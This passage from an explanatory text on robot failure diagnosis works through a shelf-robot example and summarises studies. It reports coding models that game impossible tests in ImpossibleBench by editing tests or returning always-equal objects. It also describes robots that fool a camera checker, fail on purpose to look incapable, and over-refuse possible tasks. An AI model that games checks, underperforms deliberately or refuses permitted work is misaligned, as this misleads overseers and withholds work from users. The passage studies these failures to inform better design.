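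When the two leading models missed the cause, they attributed the result to motion errors in 51% of those attempts and changed the speed, force or distance. In another 33%, they treated the odd result as a normal part of the scene. In one task, a card with one heavy end tips off a shelf if the robot slides that end out first. The two models slid the same end out again in 10 of 11 retries. None of the four models examined removed the invisible lid in 36 attempts at that task.

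Asking the models to check their work helped only slightly. On the tasks where the failure was hardest to see, telling Opus 5.5 to verify every condition of the goal raised its success rate from 0% to 13%, while telling it the cause raised the rate to 88%. Once it knew about the lid, it lowered the closed, empty gripper onto the box, confirmed that something was in the way, and pushed the lid off. Xie and colleagues turned this kind of behaviour into general instructions to make small, reversible tests and, after a failure, to change a decision that matters instead of just the speed or force. With these and a few other rules, another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1-Sol, improved from 75% to 90% within three attempts.

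Repeating an attempt from scratch can also help separate slips from deeper problems. On tasks that reset after a failure, Opus 5.5 succeeded within three attempts 58% of the time when it had no memory of earlier attempts, and 79% when it remembered them. The first figure includes gains from luck, so the 21-point difference gives a better idea of how much the model learned from its failures.

The benchmark covers only part of the shelf robot's problem. Every task is possible, so a model never has to recognise that its body can't do what it was asked to do. The models also work from written instructions, so none of the hidden causes is a badly written reward. Xie and colleagues provide good evidence that diagnosis is hard even when a solution exists, but a model that does well on these tasks might still spend months trying to fill a shelf it can't reach.

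### Reading the results together

After seeing an empty shelf, the engineer was 60% confident that the reward was at fault, 30% that the training was and 10% that the arm was. Two tests on the middle shelf can change these figures. Suppose an operator would succeed there 90% of the time if the body is capable and 2% of the time if it isn't, perhaps because the test gives the operator some unfair help. If the operator succeeds, the engineer's confidence becomes about 67% for the reward, 33% for the training and 0.2% for the arm. The engineer then scores the records and finds that the wrong shelf earns as much as the right one. If this result is certain when the reward is at fault and has a 5% chance otherwise, because of mistakes in the records, the engineer's confidence that the reward is at fault rises to about 98%.

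That calculation assumes a single fault, which is correct for the middle shelf but not for the top one. The table shows the expected result of each test if only one cause is present, and the results for the original robot's top shelf, where the reward and the arm are both at fault.

| Test | Reward at fault | Body at fault | Training at fault | Original robot, top shelf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
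| Score both behaviours | Unwanted behaviour scores as high or higher | Wanted behaviour scores higher | Wanted behaviour scores higher | Both score the same |
| Calculate reach and load, or search for a path | A motion exists | No motion exists | A motion exists | No motion exists |
| Let a person or script drive | Success | Failure | Success | Failure |
| Change the reward, then the arm | A new reward is enough | A longer arm is enough | More or better training helps, and a new reward may help too | Only both changes together work |
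| Lower the shelf | Little or no change | A jump at the computed reach | A gradual rise, or a jump somewhere else | No change with the old reward, a jump once a script drives |
| Compare commands with movements | No attempt, or an attempt at something else | A motor or joint at its limit, if the robot still tries | Poor or missing attempts, with motors within their limits | No attempt |

The body column describes an arm that is too short. If the limit is a weak motor or a poor camera, a longer arm won't help, and the engineer has to vary the motor or the camera instead.

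Two faults together produce results that don't fit any single cause. For the original robot's top shelf, the scores point to the reward, while the calculation and the operator's failures point to the body, and both results are correct. Tests that use the trained policy are the least reliable here, because one fault can hide the other. While the reward gives the robot no reason to use the top shelf, lowering the shelf or lengthening the arm will appear to have no effect. When the results conflict, the engineer should correct the fault with the clearest evidence and repeat the tests.

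A bad reward and poor training together can look like a mechanical limit. If the team corrects the reward for a robot with a 1.2 m arm and the top shelf stays empty, the team might blame the arm. If an operator can put one box on the shelf by controlling the arm directly, the arm is capable of the task.

A learning failure can't show up while the robot's body makes the task impossible. The robot can't place a box at 2.0 m with its 0.7 m arm, so none of these tests can show whether its training program would learn to do it if the arm were long enough. The team can find out only by simulating or fitting a longer arm.

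## What to change when the body is the limit

Suppose tests have shown that the robot's 0.7 m arm can't put a box on the top shelf, and the team has already corrected the reward to give a point only for a box on the shelf named on its label. If the team changes nothing else, the robot will probably learn to leave boxes labeled for the top shelf alone, especially if it loses points for each lift.

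Raising the reward for placing a box on the top shelf makes no difference, but adding points for coming close can do harm. Suppose the robot handles one box a minute. For each minute it holds up a box meant for the top shelf, it earns 1 point minus the gap in metres between its gripper and the shelf. With its shoulder 0.4 m from the rack, the gripper stops 0.43 m short, so the robot earns 0.57 points a minute. Sorting the other boxes earns 0.95 points a minute, so the robot keeps sorting. If the team then multiplies the top-shelf points by five, holding up a box earns 2.85 points a minute, and the robot does that instead of sorting.

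The robot may also find a way to score without doing the task. Suppose a camera 2 m from the rack and 0.5 m above the floor is used to check whether a box is on the top shelf. If the robot's shoulder is 0.4 m from the rack and it holds a box directly above it at a height of 1.7 m, the box is on the line from the camera to the shelf. A checker that can't measure depth might count the box as shelved, and a larger reward would then reinforce this behaviour more strongly.

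### Impossible tasks with reachable scores

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this kind of false success in AI systems that write software. It uses programming tasks from two established benchmarks, but alters the tests that check each solution so that they contradict the written specification. In one task, the correct answer for a certain input was 2, but the altered test required 3. In another version of the benchmark, the tests required two different answers to the same input. The instructions were to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model that obeys will fail every task, so any pass counts as cheating.

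GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks that involved repairing real software when one expected answer was wrong, and on 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On shorter programming puzzles with one wrong expected answer, it cheated 2.9% of the time. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote programs that returned an object that counted as equal to anything, or that tracked how often the test had called them and changed their answer accordingly. More capable models generally cheated more, although two newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

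On the puzzles with contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. Hiding the tests brought cheating on the repair tasks close to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Zhong and colleagues also let the models end a task by flagging it for a person. This cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model, with a fairly small drop in performance on the original tasks. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

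These models all date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones. The rates also don't predict how often a robot would cheat, because the shelf robot's situation differs in two ways. It can't lower the shelf with a motor command the way a coding agent can edit a test file, and it has no written specification, which the coding agents had.

A robot may still be able to score points on a task its body can't do. The short-armed robot might earn them by holding up a box if a camera awards the points, but not if a scale under the top shelf does. Hiding the camera from the robot wouldn't help during training, because the training program would reinforce any movement that fooled the camera, even if the robot couldn't sense the camera. Giving the robot a way to report that a box is out of reach is more promising, though it brings other problems.

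A false success doesn't require gaming either, as the cube left on the invisible lid in the LEAF tasks showed.

### A different body

The obvious repair is a longer arm, and a search program can help choose its length. Ha (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, had one training program adjust both the policy and the legs of simulated walking robots. The program could make each leg part up to 75% larger or smaller, while the motors, material density and reward stayed the same. A four-legged robot developed mostly longer, thinner legs, and its average score over ten training runs rose from 3,139 to 5,267.

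A two-legged robot on an obstacle course improved less, from 300 to 326. But in one comparison, it took only 12 hours to learn to complete the course with adjustable legs, compared with 40 hours with the original ones. The original legs were good enough for the course, and the new ones made a working policy easier to find. Improvement after a change of body therefore doesn't prove that the old body was incapable.

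A body search can also exploit a bad reward. Ha kept the 75% limit partly because a search without limits may produce unrealistic designs. One unrestricted walker grew so tall that it reached the exit by falling over.

With the shelf robot's original reward, 1 point for a box on any shelf, a search over arm lengths would give misleading results. Suppose the search subtracts a small penalty for the material in each centimetre of arm, and the shoulder stays 0.4 m from the rack. By Pythagoras' theorem, the arm must be 0.64 m long to reach the low shelf, 0.45 m to reach the middle one and 1.08 m to reach the top one. Since a box on any shelf earns the point, the search may well shorten the arm to 0.45 m and have the robot put all the boxes on the middle shelf. With the corrected reward, the search would lengthen the arm to 1.08 m, provided the points for 30 more boxes outweigh the material penalty.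 The team should therefore correct the reward before it lets a program design the arm.

Changing the body can also change which reward works best. Fang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMoRe*, tested this on two simulated four-legged robots, one with short legs and a bulky body and the other with long, slender legs. They trained each robot with a reward that encouraged rolling and with one that encouraged jumping. These are the average distances the robots travelled over 100 trials:

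| Body | Reward that encourages rolling | Reward that encourages jumping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short legs | 109 | 37 |
| Long legs | 5 | 60 |

A team that used only the rolling reward would conclude that short legs were about 20 times better, but it would prefer long legs if it used only the jumping reward. To compare two bodies fairly, a team needs to find a suitable reward for each. This comparison is extreme because Fang and colleagues chose the rewards to favour different ways of moving. In their wider search, bodies that did well under a standard reward often stayed efficient under others, and poor ones rarely improved. A standard reward may therefore be good enough to reject the worst bodies.

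That wider search covers bodies and rewards together. For each task, a language model proposes 25 bodies and 5 rewards, and a program trains a separate policy in simulation for each of the 125 combinations. Each policy takes about 15 minutes to train, so training them one after another takes around 31 hours. The language model then revises the best combinations by changing the reward and the body in turn.

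When the body is the main obstacle, better rewards may have no effect until the body changes. On simulated desert ground, the score was 21 with the standard body and reward, 16 after a search over rewards only, 3,743 after a search over bodies only, and 8,002 after a search over both. Searching over both gave better results than searching over bodies alone in seven of eight tasks.

These scores, however, are the distance travelled divided by the robot's volume, so a robot can score higher just by being smaller. In a running task, the best design that Fang and colleagues found ran only 53% as far as the standard robot but scored about 41 times as high, because its body was about 77 times smaller. That score works if the aim is to save material, but for a team that wanted distance it would be another bad reward, this time for the body. Ha and Fang's team both worked only in simulation, where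 a new leg doesn't have to be built.

### A platform, a lower shelf or a tool

If a longer arm is too expensive, the team can change the robot's surroundings, for example by putting the robot on a platform. The platform would have to be 0.30 m high for the robot to reach the top shelf with its arm straight up, or 0.43 m if its shoulder stays 0.4 m back from the rack.

A platform that the robot can't leave would make things worse. On the 0.43 m platform, the robot's shoulder is at 1.43 m, which is 0.93 m above the low shelf, so its 0.7 m arm can no longer reach that shelf. The robot gains 30 boxes for the top shelf but loses 35 for the low one, so the most it can sort falls from 70 to 65. No fixed height puts both shelves within reach, because they are 1.5 m apart and a 0.7 m arm covers at most 1.4 m from top to bottom. The robot needs either a ramp to get on and off the platform or a platform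 that rises and falls.

Lowering the top shelf to 1.5 m is simpler. The robot could then reach it from the floor with 7 cm to spare, and the other two shelves would stay where they are. The space above the middle shelf would shrink from 80 to 30 cm, which still fits boxes 25 cm tall. The robot could sort all 100 boxes without new hardware. But the store may have a reason for the shelf's height, such as tall goods on the shelf below.

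The robot could also hold the box on the end of a tool. The top shelf is 1.08 m from the shoulder, so the tool has to add at least 0.38 m to the arm. If the tool weighs 0.5 kg, the shoulder needs about 13 N·m to hold a 2 kg box at the shelf, which is within the motor's 20 N·m limit. But the robot has to keep the tool steep on the way up, because the box alone needs 21 N·m if the arm and tool drop to horizontal. The wrist also has to support the tool and the box, so the team would need to check its motor separately. Using a tool may also break the rules of the task, as the metal peeler did with the orange.

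After any of these changes, the robot needs more training or a new program, because its old policy was developed without a ramp or a tool.

### A smaller job

The team can also narrow the task to the two shelves within reach. The robot sorts 70 boxes, and a person shelves the other 30. If a person takes half a minute per box, this takes 15 minutes per delivery, and paying for that time may be cheaper than buying a new arm.

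The designers still have to decide what the robot should do with the 30 boxes. If the reward covers only the other 70, the robot may drop the 30 anywhere, including in front of the rack. A small reward for leaving them on a marked cart would solve this. The team should also keep reporting results for the whole delivery. If the robot scored 95% on the narrower task, an average of only 66.5 of the 100 boxes would be on the right shelf before a person stepped in.

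Narrowing the task works well here because the label shows which boxes are out of reach. In a home or a busy warehouse, nobody can list every impossible request in advance, so the robot has to recognise each one when it comes up and tell someone.

### Showing what went wrong

When a robot stops, people may not know why. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) describes a way for a robot to show through its movements both what it is trying to do and why it can't. If a cup is too heavy to lift, for example, the robot keeps its gripper on the cup and raises its elbow, as if straining.

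The program first works out how the gripper would have moved if the task had been possible. It then keeps the gripper where it got stuck and looks for a smooth, collision-free movement in which the elbow, shoulder and base imitate the missing movement. For each of these points, it tries to minimise the cost

−‖v‖ ‖w‖ (cos θ)ᵏ.

Here v is the point's movement, w is the movement the gripper would have made, and θ is the angle between them. Large movements in the right direction have the lowest cost, and a higher k makes direction matter more. Kwon and colleagues set k to 3 for the five tasks in their studies, so a movement 60 degrees off course counts for only an eighth as much as an equally large one in the right direction.

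In two preliminary studies with 60 people each, viewers preferred a fast attempt followed by a slower return. They also preferred three repetitions to one. In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot that couldn't lift a cup, open a locked cabinet, turn a locked door handle, or push a shelf forwards or sideways. Half saw the new movements, and the other half saw the best existing method, in which the robot repeatedly moved to the point of failure and back.

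95% of the people who saw the new movements picked the correct goal from four options, compared with 60% of the others. The cause was harder to identify. People ranked five possible causes, and the correct one had an average rank of 1.98 with the new movements and 3.02 without them, where 1 is best. The wrong answers included a breakdown, waiting for permission, and not knowing how to do the task, so people had to distinguish a physical limit from something close to a learning failure. The movements helped, but some people still did not rank the correct cause first. People who saw the new movements also found the robot more trustworthy and were more willing to help it.

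The method suits a robot that gets stuck while its other joints can still move. The short-armed robot would gain little from it at the top shelf, because its arm is already straight at the highest point and the elbow can't rise any further. A light or a spoken message would probably be clearer. Kwon and colleagues note that their method can't express failures of grasping or perception. The robot also has to detect that it can't do the task before it can express this.

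### Recognising impossible requests

Robots that follow spoken or written instructions often fail to recognise when they should decline. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested AI models that plan a robot's actions from a picture and an instruction. They wrote 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given, such as fetching an object that isn't there, putting a keyboard inside a cup, or smelling an orange without a smell sensor. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined or asked for clarification in 39.0% of cases. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google built for robots, did so in 16.5%.

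Adding a rule about when to abstain and some examples raised the robotics model's abstention rate from 18.2% to 93.6% on a sample of 1,000 instructions. But every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstaining, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Only 50 of the benchmark's instructions involve physical impossibility, the closest match to the shelf robot's problem, although another 1,067 require a sense or an ability that the robot lacks.

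Some of the instructions that the benchmark labels impossible may be possible. One asks for a wooden block "without touching it", and the benchmark counts a plan to move a block with another object as a failure to abstain. Depending on what the person meant, pushing the block with a stick might be a good answer. More reasoning effort made the models abstain less, and Yeke and colleagues suggest it may help them construct plausible plans or workarounds. A benchmark for abstaining therefore has to separate workarounds that would succeed from those that rely on invented facts.

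When a model controls a robot's movements directly, an unfinished task doesn't show that the robot has declined it. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight vision-language-action models on impossible or contradictory tasks, each paired with a possible version. Models that succeeded at the possible version but failed at the other often still moved towards the original object along a similar early path. Hou and colleagues call this *failed persistence*. Telling the models to check whether the task made sense did not reliably stop it, and some then did worse on possible tasks.

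Training can help more than instructions alone. In *Do What?*, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a robot model to detect instructions with false premises, explain the problem and suggest an alternative. They report a 58.89% improvement over baseline models in detecting false premises, with no loss of performance on possible tasks. The result is encouraging, but a false premise such as a missing object is often visible in the picture, and the fact that an arm is too short may not be. Hu and colleagues point out that general knowledge from training doesn't show what a particular robot can do, so the robot needs information about its own body to judge whether something is within reach.

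A robot that learns to refuse impossible tasks may also start refusing possible ones. *VLN-NF* (2026), a study of robots that navigate by following instructions, found that adding a "not found" action can make an agent give up too early. The clearest figures come from image-editing software, in *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026). When researchers reminded models that they could refuse impossible requests, the four models whose refusals rose most also refused between 17.6% and 35.6% of the possible requests. Another model refused 21.3% of the possible requests but only 16.0% of the impossible ones.

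Even a moderate rate of wrong refusals can noticeably reduce the number of tasks a robot completes, because most requests are usually possible. Suppose the shelf robot uses a learned judge that declines 90% of the boxes it can't shelve and 20% of those it can. From a delivery of 100 boxes, it declines 27 top-shelf boxes and 14 others, so about a third of its refusals are wrong. At 95% success on the remaining 56 boxes for the lower shelves, it shelves about 53 correctly, instead of the 66.5 expected without the wrong refusals. A rule that compares the arm's reach with the shelf's height would make none of these errors.

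### When declining pays too well

A team that wants its robot to report boxes it cannot handle may give the robot points for declining a box. The robot can then earn points by declining boxes that it could handle.

Suppose the corrected reward gives the short-armed robot 1 point for each box it puts on the right shelf and d points for each box it declines. A fully trained robot that sorts the 70 boxes within reach and declines the other 30 earns 66.5 + 30d points on average, while one that declines everything earns 100d. Setting d above 0.95 is a reward-design failure, because declining everything then scores higher. At d = 0.97, for example, the robot that declines everything earns 97 points, and the one that sorts the boxes within reach averages 95.6.

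A reward of 0.5 for declining may keep the robot from learning to sort, even though sorting and declining correctly would earn 81.5 points and declining everything only 50. An untrained robot gets a box onto the low shelf only 4 times in 10 and onto the middle shelf once in 10, so at first declining earns more than trying either shelf. Training will shift the policy towards declining, and the robot may never get enough practice to reach a success rate of 95%. This is a learning failure, because the reward ranks the behaviours correctly.

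Lowering d to 0.05 solves the problem for the two lower shelves, because even clumsy attempts there earn more than that. It doesn't help a robot with a 1.2 m arm that hasn't yet learned the top shelf. That robot succeeds by accident about once in 160,000 attempts, so it earns more by declining than by trying, for almost any value of d. It may keep declining top-shelf boxes permanently, which would make its arm seem too short. The team could avoid this by adding the option to decline only after the robot has learned the tasks within its reach.

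Another solution is to reward a refusal only when it is correct, which requires a feasibility test that doesn't depend on the robot's own behaviour. If the team accepts a failed attempt as proof that a task is infeasible, the robot may learn to fail on purpose. For example, it could reach for a middle-shelf box with a straight arm from too far away, and the log would show a real overload of the shoulder motor.

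Random checks can discourage the robot from refusing boxes it could shelve. Suppose a person takes control of the robot for a random 5% of the boxes it declines, and the robot loses F points whenever the person shelves one. If the person can shelve every box the robot is capable of shelving, a wrong refusal earns an average of 0.5 − 0.05F points when d is 0.5. When F is above 10, this average is negative, so a wrong refusal is worse than trying and failing, even on a shelf the robot hasn't learned yet. Correct refusals still earn half a point, because the person is using the same arm and can't reach any farther with it.
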